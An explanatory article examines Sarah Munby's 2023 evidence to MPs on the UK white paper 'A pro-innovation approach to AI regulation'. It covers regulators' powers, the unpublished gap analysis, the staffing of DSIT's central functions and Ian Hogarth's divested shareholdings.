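# Sarah Munby's evidence on the UK white paper "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation"

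## What did the white paper propose, and what was Munby's part in defending it?

The UK government published the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* in March 2023. White papers set out proposed policy, often before the government legislates. This one proposed that existing regulators, such as those for data protection, finance and medicines, deal with artificial intelligence in their own fields, with help from central government and no AI law at first. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), created that February, was responsible for the plan. Sarah Munby was its most senior civil servant, and nearly all her known public comments on the plan come from her evidence to a committee of MPs on 13 December 2023.

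The MPs belonged to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (the Committee), which scrutinises the department and had been running an inquiry into the governance of AI since 2022. Eight attended, six Conservatives and two from Labour, with the former business secretary Greg Clark in the chair. Munby sat opposite them, next to Michelle Donelan, who as secretary of state was the politician in charge of the department. Clark, a Conservative, asked the most persistent questions about the Conservative government's plan.

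In its notice of the hearing, *Oral evidence session* (2023), the Committee observed that the US and the EU were proceeding with their own AI rules. The King's Speech, which lists the laws a government plans to pass in a parliamentary session, had contained no AI bill, and the Committee wanted to know what this meant for the UK. According to the transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Clark opened by asking whether a bill was coming that session, and Donelan said no. Over the next hour, the MPs also asked when the government would respond to its own consultation on the white paper (early in the new year, Donelan said), whether anyone had checked that the regulators had the powers they needed, and what ministers would do about deepfakes in a general election.

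### The design

The white paper describes AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, instead of giving a one-line definition. Adaptivity means that developers train a system on data, and it can then draw inferences that its programmers never planned. Autonomy means that some systems can make decisions without a person intending or supervising each one. The government reasoned that adaptivity makes it hard to explain why a system produced a given result, and that autonomy makes it hard to say who is responsible for it. Individual regulators could write narrower definitions for their own fields.

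ChatGPT was four months old at the time, so there was a good case for a definition that did not depend on any particular technique. But under such a definition, a firm may not know whether borderline software counts as AI, and two regulators may give the firm different answers.

The government also chose to regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself. The white paper gives the example of a chatbot, which a clothing retailer might use to sort customer queries and a clinic might use as part of a diagnosis. The rules for these uses should differ because the potential harm differs, even though the software is very similar.

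Donelan defended this at the hearing by contrasting it with the EU's AI Act, on which European negotiators had reached a political deal days earlier. She said the Act sorted sectors by risk, which she called "quite a blunt tool". This was a little unfair to the Act, whose risk levels apply mostly to particular uses, such as screening job applicants. Her argument against a single AI regulator was better. She told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that AI is used in every sector, so a new body would duplicate the work of existing ones, and that it would take a long time to set up.

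The number of bodies involved partly supports her argument. In September 2023 the chair of a House of Lords committee studying large language models, the technology behind chatbots, wrote to ten of them on a single day. UK Parliament's *Large language models* (2023), a list of that inquiry's publications, includes letters to the financial regulators, the medicines regulator and Ofqual, which oversees exams. A new AI regulator's remit would have overlapped with all of theirs. But dividing responsibility among ten bodies can also leave gaps, or lead them to treat the same system differently.

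To keep the regulators consistent, the government gave them five principles to apply:

- Safety, security and robustness. A system should work reliably and securely throughout its life, and the people responsible for it should keep looking for risks and managing them.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability. People should be able to find out when and how an organisation is using AI, and to get an account of how it reaches decisions, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
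- Fairness. AI should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly against individuals or create unfair outcomes in a market.
- Accountability and governance. Someone identifiable should oversee the system and answer for it, including where several firms had a hand in building and supplying it.
- Contestability and redress. A person whom an AI decision harms should have a way to challenge it.

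These are fairly uncontroversial goals, but they are hard to apply because they can conflict. For example, the most accurate diagnostic system may also be the hardest to explain. The right balance may also differ between a hospital and a bank. The government left that judgement to each regulator, which would issue guidance for the firms in its field.

The white paper also proposed a set of central functions inside government to support the regulators, for instance by monitoring risks and looking ahead to new ones. The government expected to place a legal duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, but only later, "when parliamentary time allows". Until then, the principles would have no legal force of their own.

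### What a permanent secretary can say

Munby was a permanent secretary, the politically neutral official who runs a department under its secretary of state. A permanent secretary advises whichever ministers are in office and carries out their decisions. When civil servants give evidence to a parliamentary committee, they speak on behalf of their ministers. The government's guidance for such witnesses, the Osmotherly Rules, also tells them not to disclose the advice they have given.

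Munby kept to this under some pressure in March 2024, when members of the House of Lords asked what officials had known before Donelan posted a letter on social media about an academic's appointment to an advisory group. In the Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), Munby confirms that civil servants were involved but refuses to say who did what and when, explaining that officials do not deal with questions about advice in that way.

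When Munby told MPs that regulators mostly had the legislation they needed, she was stating the government's position. Her answers are therefore good evidence of how the department justified its plan, but they do not show whether she agreed with it or whether her officials had argued privately for something else. A year after the hearing, she sat beside a Labour secretary of state, Peter Kyle, as he told the same Committee, under a new chair, that it was time to put the voluntary code for the most advanced AI models into law. She did not comment on that, and in her job she could hardly have done so.

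According to her official biography, *Sarah Munby*, Munby was a partner at the consultancy McKinsey and led its strategy and corporate finance practice in the UK and Ireland before joining the government in 2019. She became permanent secretary of the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy in July 2020, moved to DSIT when it was created in February 2023, and stayed until July 2025.

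Munby had spoken in favour of the white paper once before the hearing, in a June 2023 interview with Brecknell (2023) for the magazine *Civil Service World*. She rejected the idea that civil servants do not innovate and gave the new AI framework as a counterexample. She said it was quite different from what other countries were doing, "and we think it's better", where "we" is presumably the department. She did not say what made it better, and the remark reads more as praise for her staff than as an argument about regulation.

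### The questions already on the table

By December the Committee and the government had already exchanged arguments once in writing. In August 2023 the Committee had published an interim report setting out twelve challenges: bias, privacy, misrepresentation (such as deepfakes), access to data, access to computing power, the opacity of AI systems, open-source models, copyright, liability, employment, international coordination and a possible threat to human life. In a later statement, *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023), the Committee described these as problems to address before the technology outpaced attempts to regulate it.

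The Committee was fairly positive about the white paper. It liked working through existing regulators but agreed with the government that there would be gaps, so it recommended a gap analysis to review whether the regulators' powers and skills covered the harms AI can cause. It also called for a tightly focused AI bill in the King's Speech that November, because it was concerned that other countries' rules would become the standard if the UK waited.

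The government replied in November 2023. It stood by its approach, left the detail to its forthcoming response to the consultation, and did not promise a bill. The King's Speech, already delivered by then, had not included one.

Much of the December hearing followed from this exchange. Clark's questions about computing power and open-source models came from the list of twelve, and both of the Committee's main recommendations came up again. Donelan answered the questions about legislation, so the government's case for waiting to legislate is, on the record, entirely hers. Munby's contribution was about the regulators and their progress. She offered to talk about the department's work with them while Clark was pressing Donelan on the missing legal duty, but he asked her to save it for later, and she returned to it when the MPs turned to the gap analysis.

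### How much there is to go on

Munby spoke to parliamentary committees about AI, or at least mentioned it, on these occasions:

- 13 December 2023, first session, on the governance of AI. She gave twelve answers. Five dealt with possible conflicts of interest at the government's AI taskforce, whose head, the investor Ian Hogarth, had agreed to sell his relevant holdings. Two were about staffing (around 120 people in dedicated AI teams, in a department of a little over 2,000), one about training and one about public-sector productivity. The other three were about regulation.
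- 13 December 2023, second session, on DSIT's wider work. In the Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) from this session, Munby brings up AI once, as an example of a technology with links to others such as quantum computing and semiconductors.
- 12 March 2024, before the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee. Donelan alone answered on AI regulation. Munby mentioned AI only as a tool for gathering statistics on the engineering biology sector.
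- 3 December 2024, on DSIT's work under the Labour government. Kyle took the questions about an AI bill and about regulators. In the Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024) Munby does discuss an earlier review of "pro-innovation" regulation, which is easy to mistake for the white paper. She was referring to a separate review of technology regulation by the government's chief scientific adviser.
- 30 January 2025, before the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending. This was her longest discussion of AI, but the subject was the government's own use of it. She comes closest to the white paper's concerns in a passage of the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) about standards. Government could set standards that help private firms, she said, without always making them compulsory, and she gave a voluntary commitment on AI cybersecurity as an example.

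The chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee also wrote to Munby in September and November 2023 and in October 2024. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October about Hogarth's conflicts of interest and how the department would manage them as the taskforce's work changed.

Others from DSIT also helped explain the white paper that autumn. Emran Mian, its director general for digital technologies, was the department's witness before the Committee on 8 November (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Three weeks later, the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, and the deputy director of AI regulation, Lizzie Greenhalgh, gave evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

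Very little of Munby's record concerns the white paper. Apart from the remark in *Civil Service World*, her record on it consists of three answers from a single morning, which total fewer than 400 words. In the shortest, she told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that officials were going through the regulators systematically. In another, she said that regulators could discuss AI with one another without a formal body. The longest, and the only one with a developed argument, was her reply when Clark asked whether the department could and should share its gap analysis.

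## Did existing regulators already have the powers to deal with AI?

Munby said that existing regulators already had most of the powers they needed to deal with AI. She told the Committee that they had laws requiring firms to achieve certain results, and now needed guidance and expertise in applying those laws to AI. She said this while explaining why her department would not promise to publish its gap analysis, so MPs could not yet check her claim.

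### The exchange

In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), the Labour MP Graham Stringer asked whether DSIT had begun the gap analysis that the Committee had recommended that August. Donelan replied that this was "very much at the heart" of what the central risk function, the DSIT team that supports regulators, did. Clark took that as a yes and asked whether she would publish the analysis with the response to the white paper consultation. Donelan said, "We have not done it as formally as you are identifying."

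Clark asked whether the analysis ought to be done formally. Donelan said that AI was moving so fast that an analysis done now might be totally different in a few months. Munby added that the approach was systematic, in that officials were going through all the regulators and asking about capabilities, powers and principles.

Clark asked again, this time to Munby, whether the department could and should share the analysis and keep it updated. He brought up the pandemic and said that systematic preparation is a good administrative principle when nobody knows where a threat will come from. Munby said that it was a continuous process and that "there may come a point" when sharing more details would be appropriate, but she did not commit to a document or a date. She then set out her argument about powers, and the next MP asked about staff training.

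Munby did not contradict Donelan, because work can be systematic without being formal. But it is hard to tell from their answers whether a written analysis existed.

### The argument in steps

Munby gave her reasons quickly and in a different order, but they amount to this:

1. The UK has outcome-based regulation. The law states a result, such as fair treatment, and leaves open the technology that a firm uses to reach it. Regulators therefore typically have the legislation they need.
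2. AI changes how a firm meets its obligations, but the firm must still meet them.
3. Most of what is missing is guidance and skill. Munby's example was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. Firms already had duties of fairness and non-discrimination, she said, and how to comply with them in a more sophisticated data environment was a matter for ICO guidance, not ICO powers.
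4. Regulators discover this as they learn. Some had thought they needed a new power and, after building up expertise, decided that they did not.
5. A fixed list of gaps would therefore mislead. If she could state clearly and robustly what the gaps were, the department would act on them, but most of the conversations were not going that way.

The steps about the law are fairly easy to check, but the one about regulators changing their minds is harder because Munby did not name a regulator or a power. A regulator might also drop a request because it learned that ministers have no plans to legislate.

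She also qualified her claim with "typically" and "in the main", so one counterexample does not refute it. To judge it, the MPs needed to know how many exceptions there were and how serious they were, which they would have learned from a gap analysis.

Matt Clifford, who had represented the prime minister in organising the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, supported the general idea. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in November that AI worsened many risks, such as bias, rather than creating them. But he added that it might amplify an old risk so much that it became different in kind. A popular piece of hiring software, for example, can repeat the same mistake at hundreds of firms, whereas a prejudiced manager affects applicants to only one.

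### A hiring tool, worked through

Suppose an employer buys software that scores job applications. The developer trained it on records of past hires, and it marks people down for career breaks. As a result, it rejects more women than men, though nobody intended this.

The Equality Act 2010 already covers indirect discrimination that results from using AI. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the Act applies to employers and service providers (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). Under the Act, a practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful, whether a manager or a machine applies it, unless the employer can show that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

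Data protection law also applies, because the software processes personal data. It requires the employer to treat applicants fairly and, where the processing is high-risk, to assess the risks beforehand. So Munby was right about the core of the case, that the employer cannot escape its duties by blaming the software.

ICO guidance can settle many of the remaining questions, such as how to test the software for bias and what records to keep. It can also help firms decide how much personal data to use. Data protection law requires them to use no more than they need, but William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that cutting data down sometimes makes bias worse. An employer that does not know which applicants are women, for example, will struggle to find out whether its software is rejecting them. The ICO has already published guidance on bias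 in AI under its existing powers.

An employment tribunal, not guidance, would determine whether this employer had a good enough reason to penalise career breaks. It would do so under the Equality Act, which the EHRC, not the ICO, enforces. Guidance also does little for an applicant who never learns why the software rejected her, or who cannot afford to sue. Stephenson described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, did not recognise him. The law was on his side, but his only real way to enforce it was a court case that he could not have paid for without the EHRC's support.

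Munby chose data protection to show that the question was one of guidance, but within two years the ICO was getting new powers that it expected to use on AI. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets it compel witnesses and require technical reports, which third parties write and the system's provider pays for. Malcolm said the reports would give the ICO "even deeper power" to examine how developers build and test models. He also said the ICO had the powers it needed, so the change does not prove that the old ones were inadequate.

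The same Act loosened the rules on automated decisions. Previously, a firm could leave a significant decision about someone entirely to a machine only in limited cases, for instance with the person's explicit consent. The Act allows this more widely, as long as the firm tells the person about the decision and lets them contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

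Malcolm stressed that safeguards were still central to the law and that the ICO must now write a code of practice on them. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, was much more critical, saying that the Act and the government's commercial outlook had "decimated" people's protections, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). That seems too strong given the safeguards, but the rejected applicant depends on them more than before.

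Whether she gets them may depend on how closely a person looked at her application. If a recruiter glances at the score and clicks "reject", did a human make the decision? The Joint Committee on Human Rights said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, a notice from September 2026, that the mere presence of a person was not enough and that the law needed to be clearer. The ICO's code can help define what counts as a human decision, but it cannot restore a restriction that Parliament has removed.

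### Where the powers run out

If the software had scored loan applications instead, the lender would also have answered to the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates finance. Hiring has no equivalent regulator. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that AI was in use without a regulator in areas including employment, recruitment, benefits and tax. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes, who has campaigned for an AI law, made the same complaint in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026). He wrote that some uses had "no competent regulator at all" and named job seekers among the people already affected.

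This casts doubt on Munby's method as well as her conclusion. Officials who ask every regulator about its powers can learn a lot about the fields those regulators cover, but they are much less likely to notice a field that has no regulator.

The best reply is that the ICO and the EHRC cover the whole economy. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether anything fell between the regulators, Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, said he could not immediately think of anything, largely because those two had such wide remits. This is a fair point about legal coverage, but a body responsible for every employer in the country is unlikely to know hiring software as well as the medicines regulator knows medical devices. Stephenson herself described social security as less well regulated than healthcare. She gave the example of the tax authority's attempt to find parents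 who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the parents had not permanently left.

Some laws are not outcome-based. Britain licenses human drivers, for example. In October 2023, Birtwistle pointed out in evidence to a Lords committee, published by UK Parliament, that this stops working when the car drives itself. Guidance from the licensing authority would not fix that. The government was already working on self-driving cars, though, so Munby could reasonably have treated them as a known exception.

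Chatbots are a harder case for Munby, because the gap was in her own department's flagship law. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, seven weeks before the hearing and almost a year after the release of ChatGPT. It applies to search engines, pornography sites and services where users interact with each other. A chatbot that does not connect users or search the web can fall outside the Act, however harmful its answers. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, by then the technology secretary, told MPs that chatbots might need new legislation (Hersey, 2025, *UK could need specific AI chatbot regulation, tech minister tells lawmakers*).

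Two months later, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, played the problem down. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he says that the Act already covered much of the risk from chatbots and that the gap was a theoretical possibility, but that the government was seeking powers in another bill to close it. The department found a specific gap and acted, which is arguably how Munby said her approach would work. But this took more than two years, and the department could have found the gap by comparing its new Act with the best-known AI product in the world.

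Outcome-based rules are also harder to apply to large language models. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, broadly supported the white paper. But he told the Lords committee in October 2023 that rules written in terms of consumer outcomes work only if the regulator can understand the technology and see enough of how firms developed it. According to UK Parliament's record, he said regulators differ a lot in how far they can demand information, whether they can write rules, and whether they must go to court to enforce anything. The large digital regulators, including the ICO, were fairly well placed. Munby's example was one of the best-equipped regulators in the country, so we can infer little from it about the rest.

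Even the ICO has trouble applying some rules to these models. People have a right to have their personal data deleted, but Malcolm explained that what a model has learned from that data cannot simply be deleted. The ICO therefore has to judge whether filters that block the information are good enough. This may be sensible, and it is the kind of guidance Munby meant, but it also comes close to letting a regulator decide how far a legal right applies.

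The most serious objection is that regulators had too little power over developers. In the hiring example, the employer is liable for the result, but it probably did not train the model and may have no way to inspect it. Birtwistle said in 2023 that very few regulators had the scope and powers to look "up that value chain" at the companies building general-purpose models. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights found the law "patchy and confused" and complained that developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the firms using their systems. Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC had all confirmed that they could not veto an AI product before its release.

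Narayan defended this by saying that most technologies are regulated this way. Regulators usually check whether a firm has complied after it releases a product, and he thought AI was more like the internet than like a medicine. The government's AI Security Institute tests models before release, although developers take part voluntarily. The ICO can also look at how a developer trains a model if personal data is involved.

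This is a decent answer for hiring software, since the employer knows how it will use the scores and can refuse to buy a tool the seller will not explain. It is weaker where a flaw in one model affects thousands of firms and none of them can find or repair it. Munby's argument does not deal with this case. Her example was about organisations complying with existing duties, and a developer that never makes a decision about the applicant may have few such duties.

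### What became of the gap analysis

Munby said the department had not published the review because it was ongoing. But plenty of ongoing work produces dated reports, and Clark had asked for one that the department would keep updated. The department could have listed the regulators it had spoken to and what each had asked for, with a warning that the answers might change. If most regulators needed only guidance, the list would have been good evidence for her case.

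Munby could have made the better argument that regulators speak more frankly in private. A regulator that publicly admits it lacks a power also tells the firms it oversees what they can get away with. That is a reason to leave out some details, or to wait until a fix is ready, but it hardly justifies publishing nothing.

The government's position changed quickly. In February 2024, in a statement from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Clark welcomed the news that a gap analysis would now take place. It would be odd to announce this if officials had already been doing one, so the December work was presumably looser.

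Ministers also wrote to a number of regulators, asking them to publish their strategic approach to AI by the end of April. This put some of the regulators' thinking on the record, which was more than Munby had promised. But the government did not say which regulators the policy covered. In a written answer on the website Parallel Parliament, the department explained that the white paper named none because its approach was relevant to a wide range of them. Katherine Holden of the trade association techUK had told the Lords that the UK had more than 95 regulators, some of which had not thought about AI at all. Without a list, nobody outside government could tell which bodies going through "all the regulators" would include.

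The plans were also self-assessments. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted that the key regulators "dutifully" told the Committee they were well placed to respond to AI in their sectors. They may well have been right, but a regulator has some reason to sound capable, and it can report only on its own field.

The Committee accepted the approach but did not treat the question of powers as settled. In its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2024), published that May, it found that regulators had begun to put the white paper's five principles into practice. It said their success would depend on their powers, coordination and resources. It did not find that they lacked powers in general, but it said the next government must prioritise finishing the gap analysis and acting on the findings. It also asked for the results to be published,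 as Lewis Silkin (2024), another law firm, reported.

Labour won the election that July and replied to the Committee in January 2025. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), the reply promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models and help for regulators with their sector guidance. For everyday uses of AI, this is close to what Munby had said under the Conservatives. Narayan's written answer that December, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was closer still: "AI is already regulated in the UK."

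In February 2026 Chi Onwurah, who had succeeded Clark as chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether anyone had completed the gap analysis. Narayan talked about online safety and the chatbot gap. When she pressed him, he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he had "not seen a single look" at where the gaps on AI were. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had reviewed their own powers, and offered to write to her.

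By convention, ministers do not see a previous government's papers, so officials could have done such work in 2023 despite Narayan's answer. But Munby had described a continuous process, and she ran the department for a year after the election. If it had continued, the minister for AI should have known about it.

The regulators gave Munby her best support that month. Malcolm said that where AI harms involved personal data, "clearly we have the powers that we need". Stephenson said that in dealing with bias, the EHRC lacked capacity more than powers. This was close to Munby's point, though Stephenson meant money as much as skill. Both were speaking about their own remits, and Malcolm accepted that there were open questions about the underlying general-purpose models.

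In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to access a model or halt its deployment. These gaps concern the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, so they do little to undermine Munby's claim about ordinary data protection. No government has published an equivalent list for the regulators she was talking about.

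## What were the central functions, and did they work?

The central functions were meant to fix a weakness in relying on existing regulators, none of which looks at AI as a whole. A team inside government would track risks across the economy, spot gaps between regulators and help the ones that knew little about AI. By the end of 2023 DSIT had such a team, but it was small, and officials were still working on the part that would support regulators.

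### What the government promised

The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the report of the committee that had written to ten regulators, lists seven main functions. Each was supposed to help regulators in a different way:

- Monitoring, assessment and feedback. Officials would check whether the framework was working, and regulators could tell them where it was not.
- Coherent implementation of the principles. Two regulators dealing with the same system should not interpret "fairness" in incompatible ways, so the centre would help them stay consistent.
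- Cross-sector risk assessment. A regulator mostly sees the harms in its own field. The centre would look at all of them and point out risks that nobody was handling.
- Horizon scanning. Officials would look out for new developments, which a small regulator cannot easily do alone.
- Support for innovators. In testbeds and sandboxes, firms try out products under supervision, and regulators learn about the technology as they watch.
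- Education and awareness. Businesses and the public would find out what the rules required, so regulators would have less explaining to do.
- International interoperability. Officials would follow other countries' rules, so that British regulators did not make demands that clashed with them.

This is a lot of work for one team. According to UK Parliament's transcript, Katherine Holden of techUK told the Lords committee in October 2023 that the centre should decide which tasks mattered most. Her members wanted it to start with guidance on the principles and a common definition of high-risk AI. She also said that nearly every regulator already did some horizon scanning, which the centre could build on.

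### Why the team sat inside DSIT

At the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's December hearing, the Conservative MP Chris Clarkson asked Donelan whether the central function would be a hub for existing regulators or a separate regulator. She said it was "not a regulator per se" but a support function within DSIT, and that the support might change as regulators' needs became clearer. She repeated her objections to a new AI regulator. DSIT could start a support team without waiting for Parliament.

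Those objections did not rule out making the support team independent. Holden said techUK's members wanted a body separate from ministers that reported almost directly to Parliament, though she accepted this would take more money and parliamentary time. Birtwistle saw few disadvantages. Ostmann said regulators had strongly favoured independence when his colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute interviewed them.

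Stephen Almond, an executive director at the ICO, took a different view a month later. He wanted the function to be "close to or within government", because ministers could easily ignore recommendations from a distant body. When the chair asked the other three regulators giving evidence whether they disagreed, none did, according to UK Parliament's transcript.

Almond's argument is convincing where a regulator needs a new power, since the government controls most of what becomes law. It is less convincing for monitoring, because a team inside DSIT would be judging whether DSIT's own policy worked, and DSIT ministers would decide how much of the assessment to publish.

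### How many people worked on it

Munby said around 120 people worked in dedicated AI teams, which is about 6% of a department of a little over 2,000. She put the share at between 5% and 10%, depending on the definition.

The figure of 120 leaves out people who spent only part of their time on AI, such as the online safety team, so it understates DSIT's total work on AI. It also does not show how many of the 120 were helping regulators.

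The department gave the Lords committee a more useful figure, saying that the central functions had 23 staff. Ten evaluated risk, and 13 worked on analysis, regulatory coordination and delivery. If all 23 were among the 120 dedicated AI staff Munby cited, about four in five of those staff were doing other work. The UK has around 90 regulators, so the central functions had roughly one official for every four regulators.

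Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, said that other bodies contributed to this work, including the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the AI Standards Hub. Even so, the government was spending more on frontier AI. Camrose put the budget of the new AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, at about £65 million a year, according to UK Parliament's transcript of his evidence. Lizzie Greenhalgh, the official in charge of AI regulation, did not know the central risk function's budget when Baroness Harding asked for it.

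Some regulators needed the help much more than others. These are the staff numbers that ten of them gave the Lords committee in autumn 2023:

| Regulator | AI governance or regulation specialists | Data and technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 0, though related work draws on more than 20 staff | 60 data scientists and machine learning experts |
| ICO | 9 | "Much larger number" on AI-related issues |
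| EHRC | 0 | 0 data scientists |
| Competition and Markets Authority | 0, though many staff work on AI initiatives | 9 data scientists, 3 data engineers, 20 technologists |
| Medicines regulator | 1.5 | 2 data scientists |
| Ofqual | 0 | A range of data experts |
| Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority | 1.5, with a large working group | 82 data scientists |
| Financial Conduct Authority | No figure given | More than 75 data scientists, 3 staff in an AI lab |
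| Solicitors Regulation Authority | 0 | 3 data scientists |
| Advertising Standards Authority | 0 | 5 data scientists |

The comparison is rough, because the regulators counted in different ways and most of the Bank's data scientists worked on monetary policy or in the Prudential Regulation Authority. But the EHRC had no data scientists and the whole economy to cover. Anna Boaden, its director of policy, told the Lords committee that its budget had not risen in ten years, a real-terms cut of about 30%.

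### Outside experts and Ian Hogarth's shares

DSIT also brought in people from outside the civil service. Greenhalgh said the central risk team included economists, AI forecasters, people with legal backgrounds and staff from regulators. Camrose said the AI Council, an advisory group that met quarterly, had been replaced by a pool of experts whom officials could consult as needed. He said the department had spent too much of its time preparing for one council meeting or responding to the last.

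Munby told MPs that DSIT needed both general training and specialists. Every civil servant was due to get seven hours of data training that year, and she wanted everybody to be "sheep-dipped" and DSIT to hire people close to the cutting edge.

But such people often have money in the companies they will be dealing with. The Labour MP Rebecca Long Bailey asked how DSIT had handled this for Hogarth, the unpaid chair of the AI taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. Munby said that officials had first defined the taskforce's scope, and that Hogarth had agreed to sell all his holdings within it. He would receive what they were worth on the date of his appointment, so he could not profit from anything that happened afterwards. She said she had personally gone through "every single line of his portfolio" with him.

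But Munby would not publish the details during the sales. She had told the Lords committee in October that her signed agreement with Hogarth was commercially sensitive. She now added that ongoing updates on large stakes in private companies could move the market, though DSIT might say more once the sales were complete. Long Bailey said that MPs would have to take her word for it. Munby replied that this was ultimately how the process usually worked in government.

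DSIT eventually published *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) that October, 16 months after his appointment. The version updated in February 2025 lists four holdings that fell within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth had sold the first three at their June 2023 value. He had also sold his stake in Faculty, although DSIT did not consider it a conflict. He still had shares in Stability AI but had arranged to make no personal gain from them. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had a financial interest in.

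This is close to what Munby had described, apart from the Stability AI shares. She also had a better reason for secrecy here than the one she gave for withholding the gap analysis, since a list of the powers regulators lacked would not have affected share prices.

### Did regulators need a formal forum?

Regulators could also help one another without the central team. The best-known group for this is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), whose members are the ICO, Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the Financial Conduct Authority. Clark pointed out that the DRCF chose its own members, while AI affected many more regulators, and asked who should decide its membership in future.

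Donelan said she was open to other forums if gaps appeared. Munby said "those conversations are already happening". She said regulators involved in employment or education would meet to discuss AI in their areas, and that these arrangements did not all have to be formal.

She had a point, and Almond gave the Lords committee a good example from that year. The ICO knew that its planned guidance on fairness in AI would affect equality law, so it contacted the EHRC at the start. The EHRC was not in the DRCF, but Boaden said they worked well together and did not see its absence as a particular problem. The ICO and the CMA were also planning a joint statement on how data protection and competition law fit together for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products.

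But these are all cases of overlap, where each regulator can see that the other has an interest. Where no regulator is responsible, none has an obvious reason to raise the problem. Lord Griffiths asked the regulators who would ring up and say, "Hey, there's a gap." Yih-Choung Teh of Ofcom answered that regulators could deal with overlaps reasonably well, through the DRCF and otherwise, but that genuine gaps were a bigger challenge. He and Almond thought government should lead on gaps through the central function. Employment had no regulator of its own to call the meeting, so it was an awkward example for Munby.

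Informal meetings also cannot remove legal obstacles. Ostmann said regulators found it very difficult to share information with one another, including the results of investigations, and that legislation could probably fix this fairly easily.

Donelan mentioned three times that the government had given the DRCF £2 million. Almond had told the Lords committee that the money was for an AI and Digital Hub, so it was not general funding for coordination between regulators. Firms whose questions involved more than one regulator could get a joint answer from the hub. This would help start-ups that cannot afford many lawyers, and the regulators would have to agree on what to tell them. It would do much less for a regulator outside the forum. The developer of a hiring tool, for instance, might want the EHRC's view as well as the ICO's, but the EHRC was not a member.

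### What regulators knew about the central team

Ministers and regulators described the central functions differently that autumn. On 14 November, Camrose told the Lords that working across regulators was one job of the "newly formed central AI risk function" (Parallel Parliament, 2023). A week later, Harding asked the regulators whether she was right to think that, to their knowledge, the function did not exist yet.

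Teh, of Ofcom, said people in DSIT were working on the central team and talking to Ofcom, but he did not yet understand what shape it would take. Almond, of the ICO, said he was keen to see progress. Ofcom and the ICO were among the regulators best prepared for AI, so if they could not describe the central team, smaller regulators probably could not either.

Greenhalgh's evidence on 28 November explains most of the difference. DSIT had set up the risk function first and was still establishing the other parts, including support for regulators and the exchange of knowledge between them. A team existed, but regulators were still waiting for the part that mattered most to them. This is harder to reconcile with Camrose's statement to the Lords six days later that central functions "supported and co-ordinated" the regulators (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

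The white paper had also promised regulators initial guidance on the principles within six months. In mid-October, after that deadline had passed, Baroness Featherstone asked Holden, Birtwistle and Ostmann when the six months had started. Birtwistle, who said he was being generous to officials, replied that the arrival of foundation models had disrupted the timetable and that he expected a new one soon.

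The Lords committee supported the white paper's overall approach but found the pace of setting up the central functions "inadequate" and said the slowness reflected "prioritisation choices". It asked DSIT to put more resources into the teams and publish an update on their staffing and progress.

The committee was probably right about the cause. In the same months, DSIT organised the Bletchley Park summit and turned a new taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, so it could evidently move fast on AI when ministers wanted it to. Putting frontier AI first is defensible, because the risks may be larger and no existing regulator covered it. But the plan for every other use of AI depended on regulators, who were still waiting for help.

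### The £10 million and what came after

The Lords report came out on Friday 2 February 2024, and DSIT rejected its findings in a statement the same day. The following Tuesday, the government published its response to the white paper consultation, which included £10 million for regulators' AI expertise (PublicTechnology, *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators’ AI expertise*, 2024). Donelan appeared before the Lords committee that afternoon and said the government was supporting regulators "not just with words but with actions" and was "beefing up" the central risk function (Communications and Digital Committee, *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024).

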